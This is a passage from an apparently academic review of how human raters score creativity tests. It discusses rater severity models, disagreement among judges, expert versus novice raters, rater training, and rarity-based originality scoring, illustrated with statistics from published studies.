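The many-facet Rasch model is a way to make that correction. It estimates each rater's severity alongside each person's ability and each task's difficulty, and puts them all on one scale. For a score of k as against the score just below it:

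log odds = person's ability − task difficulty − rater's severity − difficulty of reaching k

Primi and colleagues used the model to reanalyse two studies. In the smaller one, 132 people each wrote two metaphors, and three raters scored them from 1 to 5. The raters' severities ranged from −1.18 to 0.64, while the two tasks differed by only 0.40. The gap of 1.82 between the strictest and most generous raters multiplies the odds of giving the higher of two adjacent scores by about six. If the strictest rater is equally likely to give a metaphor a 2 or a 3, the most generous rater, choosing between the same two scores, will give it a 3 about 86 per cent of the time.

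In the larger study, 298 people did six tasks, and four raters scored their 9,013 different answers. The raters' severities were closer together, spanning 0.90. With all four raters' scores included, these differences cancelled out, and the corrected and uncorrected scores correlated at .99.

Primi and colleagues then deleted ratings to simulate a study that saves money by dividing the work among raters. With half the ratings left, and different pairs of raters covering different people, the uncorrected scores correlated only .79 with the full-data scores. Correcting for rater severity raised this to .95. With a quarter of the ratings and half the tasks left, the correlations were .64 uncorrected and .74 corrected. Differences in severity can therefore distort scores substantially when chance determines who rates whose work, and the model can correct much of that distortion.

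Pellegrino and colleagues found much less benefit in 2025, when they reanalysed 4,752 answers to the alternate uses task. They used judge response theory, which Myszkowski and Storme proposed in 2019 and which allows raters to differ in discrimination as well as severity. Discrimination is how sharply a rater's scores rise as ideas become more original. In the version that fitted best:

probability of a score of k or more = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × originality + d))

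Here a is the rater's discrimination, and d is the rater's leniency about giving a score of k or more. The three raters differed greatly in their leniency about giving a 5, with values of −8.14, −5.48 and −3.84. For an answer of average originality, the chance of a 5 is about 1 in 3,400 from the strictest rater, 1 in 240 from the next and 1 in 48 from the most generous.

Yet corrected and uncorrected scores correlated above .99. Pellegrino and colleagues attribute this to the high agreement between their raters, whose ICCs ranged from .84 to .91 across the three objects. Even when they deleted a third of the ratings, both kinds of score correlated .97 with the originals. This was probably partly because they drew a new pair from the three raters for each answer, so nearly every participant had some answers marked by the strict rater and some by the generous one. Primi and colleagues, by contrast,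 had given each person a fixed pair.

Neither correction addresses the disagreement over the snails. The Rasch model gives each rater a single severity for all ideas, and Primi and colleagues leave interactions between raters and other parts of the design for future work. Discrimination is also a problem because the model estimates originality from what the raters have in common, so it gives a low discrimination to anyone whose scores follow the common pattern loosely. It could therefore discount both a careless rater and the only rater on the panel who cares whether the uses would work.

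Severity can also come from a rater's own way of thinking. In *The underlying cognitive mechanisms of the rater effect*, highly original people tended to give other people's ideas lower marks, especially ideas that combined remote things, likely because those things seemed less remote to them. In *Assessing Raters*, Ceh, Edelmann and colleagues (2021) studied discernment, or how well a rater tells more creative answers from less creative ones. Novices with more creative potential and more creative achievements were more discerning, as were those who were open to experience, took their time and felt motivated. But generous raters were also more discerning. Dropping the strictest or the most generous rater to raise agreement could therefore remove a good judge.

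Instructions do not always remove differences in severity between raters. In the 2008 poetry study, Kaufman and colleagues asked raters to put roughly equal numbers of poems at each of the six levels, which would have given every rater an average of about 3.5. The students' average was still 1.4 points above the poets'.

### The answers that divide trained judges

Some disagreement comes from how severe each rater is, but some answers divide almost any panel. Dumas and colleagues set out to find which ones. They gave 387 American pupils, aged about 8 to 12, 27 prompts and asked for one surprising answer to each. Nine prompts asked for a use for an object, nine for an example (such as something loud), and nine for the end of a sentence. The children left 788 of the 10,449 possible answers blank.

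Five research assistants from the project scored the answers for originality from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them. They had trained together and been told to keep 1 and 5 for rare cases. Cronbach's alpha was .844, which most researchers would accept without question. But all five gave the same score to only 588 answers, or about 6 per cent, and an ICC that required exact agreement was .224. Part of the gap comes from the number of judges, since an alpha of .844 for five judges implies a reliability of about .52 for one. Under the stricter measure, a 3 and a 4 also count as disagreement.

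For each answer, the researchers calculated the variance of the five scores and tried to predict it from the answer, the task and the child. They measured originality with software that estimates how far apart in meaning the prompt and the answer are. They could not use the judges' average score for this, because an average near the end of a scale leaves little room for variance. A regression method that discards unhelpful predictors kept 17, including combinations of predictors, and these accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in disagreement between answers. That figure comes from the same answers used to build the model, so it would probably be lower for new ones.

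The strongest effect was that the judges disagreed more about unoriginal answers than original ones. They also disagreed more about uses than examples or sentences, more about long answers than short ones, and more about answers from younger children and from boys. The table gives some of the answers they disagreed about.

| Prompt | Answer | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Something loud | Screaming | 1 to 3 |
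| A use for a toothbrush | When it is alive, it can brush your teeth | 1 to 5 |
| A use for a hat | Cut off the brim so that it looks silly | 1 to 4 |
| A use for a lightbulb | Fit it in a lunch box to light and warm the food, with the glass as a guard | 3 to 5 |
| "At a sleepover, we..." | Studied | 2 to 4 |
| Something smelly | A gorilla being sick | 3 to 5 |

The toothbrush is the clearest case, because brushing teeth is an ordinary use but a living toothbrush is an unusual idea, and the score depends on which part the judge has in mind. This looks like the valid disagreement that Baden and colleagues describe in texts with more than one meaning. Dumas and colleagues suggest that judges are also tempted to consider whether an idea would work when the prompt is about uses, although they were trained not to. These explanations are plausible, but they are the researchers' interpretations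 of the answers, and nobody asked the judges to explain their scores.

The result for unoriginal answers is less obvious. Dumas and colleagues suggest that judges who work in a creativity laboratory look for highly original ideas, and so distinguish less carefully among dull ones. Pellegrino and colleagues' results fit this, since their three raters also gave much less precise information about the least original answers. If so, a panel can reliably pick out the best ideas without reliably telling poor ones from middling ones, and a single reliability coefficient would not show the difference.

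The finding about length conflicts with *Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?*, which found that the invented creatures everyone rated highly tended to be complete and detailed. Detail may make a drawing look finished but give raters more to judge in a written answer. The lightbulb lunch box, for example, contains at least three ideas. Length can therefore be an irrelevant trait that raises agreement in one task but lowers it in another.

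Some of the combinations matter for fairness. The judges disagreed more about answers from Latino children who were learning English or had special educational needs, and more about highly original answers from children their schools had classed as gifted. The judges did not know the children's identities, so they could not have been reacting to them. Dumas and colleagues think that children with less English may have expressed their ideas more ambiguously. Whatever the cause, these children's scores are less dependable than an alpha of .844 suggests, which would matter if a school used a cut-off to select pupils. Dumas and colleagues add that researchers now use ratings like these to train automatic scorers.

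### Experts and novices

If raters disagree because they know different things, we might expect experts to agree better than novices. In the poetry study, the ten poets did agree better than the 106 students. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, repeated the comparison with 203 short stories. The writers chose one of two titles, "2305" or "execution", and had ten minutes to write. The experts were ten published writers, most with graduate degrees in creative writing or English. The student writers and student raters match those in the poetry study exactly in number, sex and age, so they were probably the same people.

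| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha, 10 experts | .83 | .92 |
| Cronbach's alpha, 106 students | .94 | .93 |
| Students, adjusted to a panel of 10 | .58 | .53 |
| Correlation between experts' and students' averages | .22 | .71 |
| The same, corrected for unreliability | .24 | .77 |

The third row gives Spearman-Brown predictions. Nobody drew actual panels of ten students, so whether their agreement would have matched the predictions remains untested.

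The students agreed with one another slightly less on stories than on poems, yet their average ratings were much closer to the experts' on stories. Their agreement with one another therefore did not show how far they shared the experts' standard. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains the difference, since more people read fiction than poetry. Even for stories, they did not think a correlation of .71 was high enough for students to replace experts.

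In other studies, novices agreed well with one another, or better than experts did. Kaufman and colleagues mention a study of Amabile's in which 14 people with no training in art rated 20 collages with a reliability of .93. That implies a reliability of about .49 for a single rater, compared with .33 for a single poet judging poems. Dumas and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Lu and Luh in which expert design engineers agreed notably less than non-experts did when rating students' designs.

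Dumas and colleagues offer two explanations for the engineers' disagreement. Each engineer may have built up different knowledge over a career and so compared the designs with different things, or the engineers may not have been motivated to take much trouble over students' work. A reliability coefficient cannot distinguish these explanations, but they have opposite implications for choosing judges. If the first is right, the disagreement reflects expert knowledge, which a researcher would lose by choosing the novices for their higher reliability. If the second is right, the disagreement mostly reflects carelessness, and the novices might well be the better judges.

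According to Dumas and colleagues, a 2009 study by Kozbelt and Serafin found that artists judging drawings attended to originality, while non-artists attended to realism. Realism is easy to agree about, so a panel of novices could have a high alpha but little validity. But novices do not always miss originality. Kaufman and colleagues cite a 1996 study of student art in which experts' and interested non-experts' ratings of originality correlated significantly, while their ratings of craftsmanship and quality did not. If raters gave only one overall score, disagreement about craftsmanship and quality could hide their agreement about originality.

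Some raters fall between novices and experts. Gifted high-school students with a strong interest in writing agreed well with one another, and their ratings correlated with those of expert writers. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, reviewed such studies and concluded that these "quasi-experts" may be a reasonable compromise, but that novices may be a poor choice. This advice is hard to apply to tasks such as listing uses for a brick, where nobody is clearly an expert.

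### How people weigh novelty and usefulness

People with the same knowledge can value different things in an idea. *Evaluating Creativity* tested this with 121 people, of whom 112 gave usable ratings of 48 uses for a table or a shoe. They rated every use for novelty and usefulness, and then for creativity, on scales from 1 to 7. They did the same for ten real proposals for reviving declining cities. A separate regression for each person estimated how much weight their creativity ratings gave to novelty and to usefulness.

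| | Average weight | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses: novelty | .48 | .33 |
| Uses: usefulness | .08 | .33 |
| City proposals: novelty | .38 | .39 |
| City proposals: usefulness | .24 | .38 |

On average, people relied mainly on novelty when judging uses for a shoe, and gave usefulness more weight when judging plans for a city. The weights varied widely between people in both tasks. Some of this variation is chance, particularly for the city plans, because ten plans are too few to estimate anyone's weights precisely. But chance doesn't explain all of it, since letting the weights vary from person to person improved the fit of a model that analysed everyone's ratings together.

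Differences in how raters weight novelty and usefulness are big enough to matter. Two people might see exactly the same novelty and usefulness in every use for a brick but weight them differently. One is a standard deviation above average in the weight given to novelty and a standard deviation below average in the weight given to usefulness (.81 and −.25). The other is the reverse (.15 and .41). If novelty and usefulness are uncorrelated and nothing else affects the scores, their creativity ratings will correlate at only about .05. Correcting for severity or asking them to concentrate would not help. They would need to agree on what creativity is, or rate novelty and usefulness separately and let the researcher combine the two.

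Personality explained little of the difference in how raters weighted novelty and usefulness. People who scored higher on openness to experience gave novelty more weight when judging uses, but the correlation was only .23, or about 5 per cent of the variance. With the city proposals, the same trait correlated at .20 with giving usefulness more weight. Willingness to take risks made no detectable difference. These relationships are too weak for a researcher to select a like-minded panel using a personality questionnaire.

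Novelty and usefulness are also broad criteria. Loewenstein and Mueller identified 26 cues that people use to decide whether an idea is creative, and found that cultures differ in the cues they rely on. A panel from one culture may therefore agree partly because its members share cues that other people would not use. Workplace culture may also matter. Dumas and colleagues describe 2017 studies in which people in organisations that valued creativity saw more novelty in the ideas they judged.

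### Schools of essay readers

The same problem had arisen much earlier in essay marking. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) correlated the marks that 20 readers had given to 38 essays, comparing every reader with every other. Factor analysis is normally used to find groups of tests that measure the same ability, but they used it to find groups of readers with the same taste. They found a large general factor, meaning that the readers agreed considerably, and three weak groups that might have been schools of thought. They warned that the groups might also be due to chance. With 38 essays, a correlation can easily be .16 too high or too low, and 20 readers produce 190 correlations in which to find a pattern.

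*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) examined why judges of applicants' writing disagreed, as a first step towards helping them agree more closely. The study was done for the Educational Testing Service, an American organisation that runs admissions tests. More than half the variability in the grades came from random error or from the preferences of individual readers. The readers also fell into distinct groups, some of which gave most weight to the ideas in an essay and others to matters such as mechanics or wording.

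Readers from different schools of thought disagree systematically because they value different qualities in an essay. If an examining board hires mostly readers who care about mechanics, its marks will be consistent, but a pupil with good ideas and poor spelling will do badly. Training all the readers to follow one school would raise agreement in the same way. A board could instead assign each essay to readers from different schools, which would lower the reliability coefficient but let more of the essay's qualities count.

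### What a second rating adds

Diederich and colleagues' figure of more than half combines error and individual preference, because no analysis can separate the two when each judge rates each item only once. If a poet gives a poem a 2 when the other poets give it a 5, the data would be the same whether the poet disliked the poem or was distracted. Adding more poets would give a better estimate of the combined share, but not of how much of it is error and how much is preference.

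Having the same poet rate the poems twice can separate personal taste from lapses of attention, because only taste should recur. Leaving severity aside, the share of variance due to personal standards is the correlation between one rater's two sets of scores minus the correlation between two raters' scores. For the poets judging science-fiction poems, the implied correlation between two raters is about .33. The table shows two possible results if each poet scored the poems again some months later. It gives how each result would divide the remaining 67 per cent of the variance, and how reliably each way of getting a second score would then measure what the poets have in common.

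| Correlation of a poet's first and second scores | Personal standard | Noise | Average of one poet's two scores | Average of two poets' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | 47% | 20% | .37 | .50 |
| .40 | 7% | 60% | .47 | .50 |

If the poets have strong personal standards, a second reading by the same poet adds almost nothing, and the choice of poets matters a great deal. If they are mostly inconsistent from one reading to the next, a second reading is almost as good as adding another poet, and clearer instructions or a lighter workload might help.

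When people rate the same work twice, they may remember their first scores and copy them, which makes noise look like a personal standard. If their standards drift between sessions, the analysis will mistake a personal standard for noise. The two sessions also need to be independent. Kaufman and colleagues had their raters read every poem twice, but the raters sorted the poems into low, medium and high on the first reading to guide the numerical scores they gave on the second. Comparing the two would therefore not have shown how consistent the raters were.

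When repeat ratings are impossible, a researcher can still look for patterns across many ideas. Random lapses would not make a rater consistently favour novel ideas, so the weights estimated in *Evaluating Creativity* capture part of each rater's personal standard from a single creativity rating per idea. The weights do not fully replace repeat ratings. A rater who liked a use for a shoe may have rated it higher on both novelty and creativity, which would exaggerate the weight on novelty. Also, a regression can find only the preferences that the researcher measured, so any others would still count as noise.

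## Experiments that change the raters' instructions, workload or training

Analysing a panel's scores can suggest why its members disagree. To test that explanation, researchers have to change something about the rating process and see whether agreement rises or falls. They have tried giving raters less to judge at once, telling them what to ignore, training them beforehand and choosing them according to their own creativity. Most of these studies measured agreement, but fewer compared the scores with evidence from outside the panel about how creative the work or its maker was.

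### Rating whole lists

Snapshot scoring saves time by having the rater read a person's whole list of ideas and give it one score, instead of scoring every idea separately. The rater makes fewer ratings, but each one is harder, and raters who agree about every idea can still disagree about the list. Suppose a list of uses for a brick contains building a wall, propping a door open and making a dance floor for snails, and three raters all think these uses deserve a 1, a 2 and a 5. One rater averages them and gives the list a 3. Another rewards the best idea and gives the list a 5. The third thinks most of the list is dull and gives it a 2.

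Boris Forthmann and colleagues (2017), in *Missing creativity*, linked this kind of disagreement to cognitive workload, the mental effort that a rating demands. Raters disagreed more when they scored whole lists and when test-takers were told to be creative. The two findings may be connected. Someone asked only for uses might list a wall, a house and a garden path, and all three raters would give that list a 1. Someone told to be creative might add the snails, and the score would then depend on how each rater combines good ideas with dull ones.

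The finding about instructions seems to conflict with the result from American schoolchildren, whose less original answers divided the judges most, but the studies differed in two ways. Dumas and colleagues had their judges score single answers, so no judge had to give one score to a list of mixed quality, and they had asked every child for a surprising answer. Judges may disagree most about middling ideas, because everyone can see that building a wall is ordinary. If so, telling adults to be creative would replace some plainly ordinary answers with middling ones and increase disagreement. Among children who were all trying to surprise, the least original answers would often be middling already, and the more original ones would be easier to recognise. A researcher could test this by collecting answers with and without the instruction and having raters score them first singly and then as lists.

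### Untrained raters online

Hass and colleagues tried both methods with untrained raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The answers came from 80 people in the 2008 study by Silvia and colleagues. They had listed uses for a brick and a knife, and the consequences of people no longer needing sleep and of people being 12 inches tall. Three raters scored all 2,091 answers one by one, while three others gave each list a single score.

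Hass and colleagues asked the first group to give similar scores to similar answers, such as "door stop" and "hold a door open". They asked the second to score each list by the majority of its ideas, so that people would not earn high marks just for writing a lot.

The correlations in the table, calculated from the variances that Hass and colleagues published, show how closely two raters' rankings of people on the same task would agree.

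| | Single ideas, then averaged | Whole lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters, uses | .75 | .08 |
| Correlation between two raters, consequences | .60 | .11 |
| Reliability with 3 raters and 2 tasks, uses | .65 | .33 |
| Reliability with 3 raters and 2 tasks, consequences | .52 | .33 |

The snapshot raters hardly agreed, even though they had a rule for combining ideas. Part of the difference arises because averaging a rater's scores for single ideas tends to cancel out lapses, while a snapshot is one judgement, with nothing to average. The comparison also rests on only six raters, and three other people might have done better with the lists. A student thesis by Kittel also found better agreement for single ideas than for snapshots.

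Even for single ideas, two tasks were too few. Ten raters would have raised the reliability of the uses scores only to .69, because people who had good ideas for a brick did not always have good ideas for a knife. Hass and colleagues recommend three raters with at least four uses tasks or eight consequences tasks for a reliability of .80. The reliabilities calculated from their published variances are slightly lower, about .79 and .77 respectively.

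None of the snapshot designs considered, with up to ten raters or ten tasks, reached .80. By the same formula, snapshot scoring of uses would need about ten raters and seven tasks to reach that level. For 80 people, that is 5,600 ratings of whole lists, compared with about 6,300 ratings of single ideas in the recommended design. Snapshot scoring would save little work, and each test-taker would have to do three more tasks.

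These figures apply to comparing people with one another. The raters differed so much in how generously they scored that reliability for absolute decisions stayed below .80 in every design, so the scores are not reliable enough for a school to apply a fixed cut-off. With only two online raters using the same scales, reliability in *Use or Consequences* ranged from .48 to .70 across six tasks.

To check validity, Hass and colleagues correlated the new scores with those that the original raters had given the same answers in 2008.

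| Task | Single ideas | Whole lists |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for a brick | .80 | .41 |
| Uses for a knife | .82 | .57 |
| People 12 inches tall | .56 | .30 |
| No need for sleep | −.10 | .27 |

Untrained raters scoring single ideas could evidently replace the original raters on the uses tasks. But comparing the two panels does not test their scores against an outside measure of creativity, because both panels read the same answers and could have shared the same bias. Fluency, at least, was not a large source of bias, since no score correlated above .26 with the number of ideas on the same task.

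The sleep task results are harder to explain. The consequences scale gave top marks to "very imaginative/detailed" answers, whereas the original raters had looked for uncommon, remote and clever ones. Hass and colleagues wanted to reward several steps of reasoning. "No need for beds" takes one step, but "beginning of an energy crisis" takes several, because people who stay up at night need more light. The wording might also have favoured long answers, but Hass and colleagues did not check how length was related to the scores. The new raters agreed fairly well about consequences overall, so they may have been consistently applying a different standard. But the original consequences scores were not very reliable, so it is hard to say which panel was at fault.

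### Telling judges what to ignore

In *A CAT with caveats*, Jeffries (2015) tested a rule that narrows what judges consider but leaves them to decide what creativity is. In his pilot studies of graphic design, panels had reached reliabilities of only .56 for T-shirt designs and .69 for expressive lettering. The judges seemed to differ over how much technical finish should count.

For the main experiment, 16 professional designers judged 60 works by 30 students, who had each done two tasks. One was to convey a word through its lettering, for example by rotating the C of "coffee" to look like a coffee pot. The other was to pair two images, such as a spiral shell and a satellite picture of a tornado. For each task, Jeffries randomly assigned eight designers to receive ordinary instructions for the consensual technique. The other eight also read that creativity probably overlaps with aesthetic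 appeal and technical execution, but that they should rate the works solely on creativity.

| | Lettering | Image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha, ordinary instructions | .73 | .75 |
| Cronbach's alpha, creativity only | .82 | .80 |
| Implied for one judge, ordinary instructions | .25 | .27 |
| Implied for one judge, creativity only | .36 | .33 |
| Correlation between the two panels' averages | .82 | .62 |

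This is the best case for clearer standards, because technical finish is arguably not part of creativity. The rise in alpha also fits Jeffries's suspicion about the pilot studies. If all the designers had given finish the same weight, telling them to ignore it would have removed something they agreed on, and alpha would probably have fallen. But the gains are small, and Jeffries reports no test of whether they could be due to chance. A panel of 14 instead of eight should also reach an alpha of .82 for lettering with ordinary instructions.

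Jeffries assumed, but did not show, that the rule made the ratings more valid. Nobody rated the works' technical quality, so there is no way to tell whether the designers ignored it. Teaching staff had already graded the students' work for creativity, which provided an outside measure. Jeffries used these grades to select works of varied quality but does not report whether either panel's ratings matched them.

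The correlations between panels give some indirect evidence. For lettering, the correlation is .82, slightly above the .77 expected if two panels with these reliabilities measured the same thing, so the rule seems to have reduced the scatter in the designers' scores without changing what they measured. For image pairs, the correlation is .80 after correction for unreliability, so the rule may have changed the standard somewhat, for better or worse.

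Jeffries gives more weight to another comparison. Students' scores on the two tasks correlated at .43 under the creativity-only rule and at .11 under ordinary instructions. If some students are more creative designers than others, their scores on the two tasks should correlate. Technical skill probably carries over between tasks too, so rewarding it should have raised the correlation, but the panel that was free to reward it produced the lower one. The comparison supports the rule only modestly, because with 30 students a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

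It is also debatable whether finish can be separated from creativity in graphic design. A rotated letter C works as a coffee pot only if the designer chooses the right typeface. Jeffries himself calls the distinction "rather thin" in some design fields, and notes that creativity and technical quality correlated at .77 in one of Amabile's studies.

### Rubrics and lessons for raters

Researchers often train raters and then report high agreement without comparing them with an untrained group. For *Are children really more creative than adults?*, five experienced raters practised under supervision and discussed their uncertainties before scoring drawings and uses for objects. Cronbach's alphas ranged from .79 to .98. In *Puffed Up Creativity?*, raters calibrated their judgements together and then counted each person's unusual uses for a brick, with an alpha of .97. They treated building a wall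 or a house as usual and keeping fit as unusual. Because every unusual use counted equally, a dance floor for snails would score no higher than lifting the brick for exercise.

In *Beyond subjective judgments*, Zedelius, Mills and Schooler (2018) adapted a rubric that scores short stories for vivid images, a distinctive voice and an original plot. Raters used it on stories by two groups of students, of 133 and 128, and agreed well. The ratings also correlated with the writers' results on divergent thinking and word-association tests and with their reports of their own creative activities and achievements, none of which depend on the stories. But no panel rated the stories without the rubric, so the study cannot show whether the rubric made the ratings more valid.

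Zedelius and colleagues had also removed a fourth criterion, characterisation, because the stories were too short for raters to judge it reliably. That was reasonable for this task, but raters using the final rubric could give only indirect credit to a story whose main strength was its characters.

Three training studies used experts as the standard. Dollinger and Shafran (2005), in *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research*, had five artists and five psychologists rate drawings by 200 university students. The psychologists first looked at 16 drawings from an earlier study, chosen to show the range of quality. The two panels' average ratings correlated at .91 and had nearly identical correlations with other measures of creativity. This is unusually good evidence that one panel could replace the other. But every psychologist had seen the examples, and they might have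 agreed with the artists without them.

An experiment that Martin Storme and colleagues published in 2014 compared trained raters with an untrained control group. According to Pacific Standard's *Can You Learn to Judge Creativity?*, the trained raters had a short lesson on the components of creativity, then practised rating children's paintings from 1 to 7 and learned what score an expert panel had given each one. The control group did an unrelated task with the paintings. Afterwards, the trained raters' scores were closer to the experts', but the untrained raters agreed with one another just as much as the trained raters or the experts did.

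Training brought the raters' judgements closer to the experts' without making the raters agree more among themselves. A researcher who looked only at agreement within each group would have concluded that the lesson achieved nothing. The researchers could not tell what the untrained raters were agreeing about, but suggested that they may have had similar tastes because most of them were young female students.

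The trained raters were also more consistent with their own earlier scores when they rated the same paintings four weeks later. The lesson may have given each of them a steadier standard, even though their standards were no closer together. The experiment measured validity by agreement with experts, and the trained raters had practised with the experts' scores. Their improvement shows that people can learn an expert panel's taste, but showing that the experts' taste was better would require another criterion.

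In *Effects of Training Novice Raters in Creativity* (2016), a conference poster, novices learned to rate the quality and originality of solutions to problems. Their rubrics varied in detail, and only some of them practised with feedback. Detailed rubrics and practice brought their ratings of quality closer to those of experts, but not their ratings of originality. Perhaps it is easier to write down what makes a solution good than what makes it original. If that holds for other tasks, training would help raters least when they judge uses for a brick, where researchers usually want to measure originality.

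### Choosing raters by their own creativity

Another way to improve a panel is to choose its members more carefully. *Are Creative People Better than Others at Recognizing Creative Work?* (2020) points out that the consensual technique assumes people with high ability in a field will be excellent judges of work in it. In *Variability of creativity judgments*, ratings of advertisements varied with the judges' own originality and with the instructions or training they had received.

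In *Using Creativity Levels as a Criterion for Raters Selection in Creativity Assessment*, Yin, Hazeri and colleagues (2022) asked 90 Chinese designers to score six drawings for originality, elaboration, fluency and flexibility, then to fill in two questionnaires about their own creativity. Several of the designers' ratings were related to their scores on the questionnaire about how they think when they create, but none were related to their scores on the one about skills for expressing creativity. Yin and colleagues conclude that researchers could select raters by their creativity. However, they did not test whether the more creative designers agreed more with each other or rated more accurately, so the results give no reason to prefer more creative raters.

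*Assessing Raters* links novices' creative potential to their discernment, which is a better reason to select creative raters, even if they agree no more than other raters do.

*The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions* tests selecting raters by expertise. It compares each group of raters' creativity scores for pictures with an outside criterion, the expertise of the people who made the pictures.

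| Raters | Correlation with the creator's expertise |
|---|---|
| Experts | .24 |
| Quasi-experts | .17 (not statistically significant) |
| Non-experts, two groups | −.28 and −.35 |
| All groups together | −.07 (not statistically significant) |

The non-experts tended to prefer pictures by less expert people, and the pooled ratings of all the groups had no detectable relationship with expertise. Adding raters with a different standard can therefore make an average less valid. Still, a regression that gave the non-experts' ratings a negative weight alongside the experts' ratings explained 21 per cent of the variance in expertise, compared with about 6 per cent for the experts' ratings alone. Both groups may have responded to some quality, such as simple prettiness, that had little to do with expertise, and subtracting one set of ratings would partly remove it. Expertise is not the same as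 creativity, so this result does not show which group judged creativity best.

### A direct test of the trade-off

*More than the eye of the beholder*, by Birney, Beckmann and Seah, reports the experiment closest to a direct test. Ninety business students each designed a greeting card on a computer in ten minutes, then rated the creativity of their own card and another student's. Birney and colleagues randomly assigned them to three ways of rating. One group first scored each card on 45 scales, such as common to astounding. Another group wrote down their own criteria and applied those. The last group gave only an overall rating. Thirty other students, who had made no cards, also rated the cards, with 15 of them rating each one, and the study measured accuracy as closeness to their average.

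The rating method had no detectable effect on the accuracy of creativity ratings, which were typically about one standard deviation from the yardstick. Criteria did seem to improve accuracy in one situation, when students judged how well their own card would sell before seeing anyone else's.

However, each student rated only two cards, one of them their own, so Birney and colleagues could not tell whether criteria raised agreement. Their separate yardstick also came from students who rated without criteria, which might have favoured the group that did the same. Jeffries, by contrast, had measured agreement under randomly assigned rules but had no separate yardstick.

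To test the effect of instructions directly, a researcher could collect people's suggested uses for several objects and randomly assign raters to a loose or a strict scoring rule. All raters would score the same answers independently, and the two panels would be the same size, each large enough that one unusual rater could not decide the result. Some raters would score the answers again weeks later, so that the researcher could separate their personal standards from random variation in their scores.

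The criterion would have to come from another source, such as the test-takers' creative achievements over the following years or experts' ratings of their other work. It should also be free of the bias being tested. If the strict rule rewards detail and the criterion is essay ratings from judges who preferred long essays, the rule will look more valid than it is.

If a strict scoring rule raises agreement and the scores still measure the same thing, their correlation with a criterion should rise too. Suppose that scores under a loose rule have a reliability of .60 and correlate at .30 with later achievement. If the strict rule raises reliability to .90, the correlation should rise to .30 × √(.90 / .60), or about .37. If it stays at .30, the strict scores contain less of whatever predicts achievement, and the extra agreement has only made up for the loss. If it falls below .30, the strict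 rule has made the scores worse at predicting achievement.

Such differences are hard to detect. A researcher would need answers from roughly 800 people to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing .37 from .30 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Jeffries had work from 30 students, and Birney and colleagues had 90 cards.

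## Comparisons of scoring rules on the same answers

An easier way to test a scoring rule is to apply several rules to one set of answers and correlate each set of scores with something else known about the people who wrote the answers. Because the answers stay the same, any difference between the correlations comes from the rules or from chance. Silvia, Winterstein and Willse wrote in *The Madness to Our Method* (2008) that few researchers had done this, and they offered their raw data to anyone who wanted to try.

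### Points for rare answers

Rules that reward rarity leave scorers very little to decide. Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan formalised one in 1965, in which an answer earns 1 point if only one person in the sample gave it and 0 otherwise. The manual for the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a widely used set of divergent thinking tests, instead lists common answers that earn no points for originality. Answers not on the list earn points.

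Other researchers score originality using percentage cutoffs. In *Development and validation of interactive creativity task platform*, people thought of unusual uses for bamboo chopsticks. A use earned 2 points if fewer than 2 per cent of people gave it, 1 point if 2 to 5 per cent did, and 0 if more than 5 per cent did. When several scorers marked 20 of the tests, their coefficient of agreement was .94 for originality, almost as high as the .96 for fluency. Baer remarks that clear instructions can virtually guarantee such agreement, which then shows only that judges can follow directions.

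Scorers still have to decide whether "make a brick path" and "make a brick sidewalk" are the same idea, and whether to throw out bizarre answers. Silvia and colleagues object that such scoring is less objective than it looks, and that nobody can measure the differences between scorers when a study has only one.

The rule would have faults even if scorers agreed completely. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl are three of the 20 people in a study, and the researcher later tests 180 more.

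| Person | Uses for a brick | Points among 20 people | Points among 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Grind it into red pigment; give it to snails as a dance floor | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | Build a wall; build a path; prop a door open; hold down a tarpaulin; steady a table; crack nuts; keep a gate shut; sharpen a knife | 5 | 0 |
| Carl | Build a wall; "purple Tuesday" | 1 | 1 |

Ben scores highest in the small sample because he wrote more. His last five uses are practical and fairly dull, but none of the other 19 people gave them. In the larger sample, someone else gives each of them, and someone also suggests grinding a brick into pigment. Carl's nonsense answer still earns its point, so he ties with Anna.

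The chance that an answer is unique depends on the size of the sample. If one person in a hundred would give a certain answer, the chance that nobody else in the sample gives it is 83 per cent in a sample of 20 (.99¹⁹) and 14 per cent in a sample of 200 (.99¹⁹⁹). Fixed lists and percentages avoid this problem, although a percentage still has to be estimated from a sample. *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* calculates that a researcher needs 259 people to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that an answer given by 2 per cent of the population falls below a 5 per cent cut-off.

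Forthmann, Paek and colleagues (2020), in *Scrutinizing the basis of originality in divergent thinking tests*, measured how precise such estimates are. They reanalysed 900 different uses that 202 people had given for a paperclip, a garbage bag and a rope. The reliability of the frequencies, meaning how well they separated rare ideas from common ones, was between .62 and .67. In smaller samples drawn from the same data, reliability for the paperclip was .59 with 150 people, .47 with 100 and .14 with 50. Wallach and Kogan's study had 151 people. Forthmann and colleagues estimate that a reliability of .80 would require 300 to 400 people.

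The estimates were least reliable (about .50) for answers that only one person gave, which are the only answers that earn points under Wallach and Kogan's rule. Two scorers could therefore agree on every point even though the scores depended largely on who else was in the sample.

### The overlap with fluency

Ben's advantage also appears in real data. Silvia and colleagues report that fluency and uniqueness correlated at .89, after correction for measurement error, in Silvia's reanalysis of Wallach and Kogan's results. In the 2008 norms for the verbal Torrance tests, the median correlation between fluency and originality was .88. Silvia, Winterstein and Willse call the two scores interchangeable.

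Correlations this high can arise even if nobody is more original than anybody else. Suppose that every idea, whoever has it, has the same chance p of being unique. People with more ideas will then have more unique ones, and the correlation between the two totals will be:

correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − p) × mean number of ideas / (p × variance in number of ideas))

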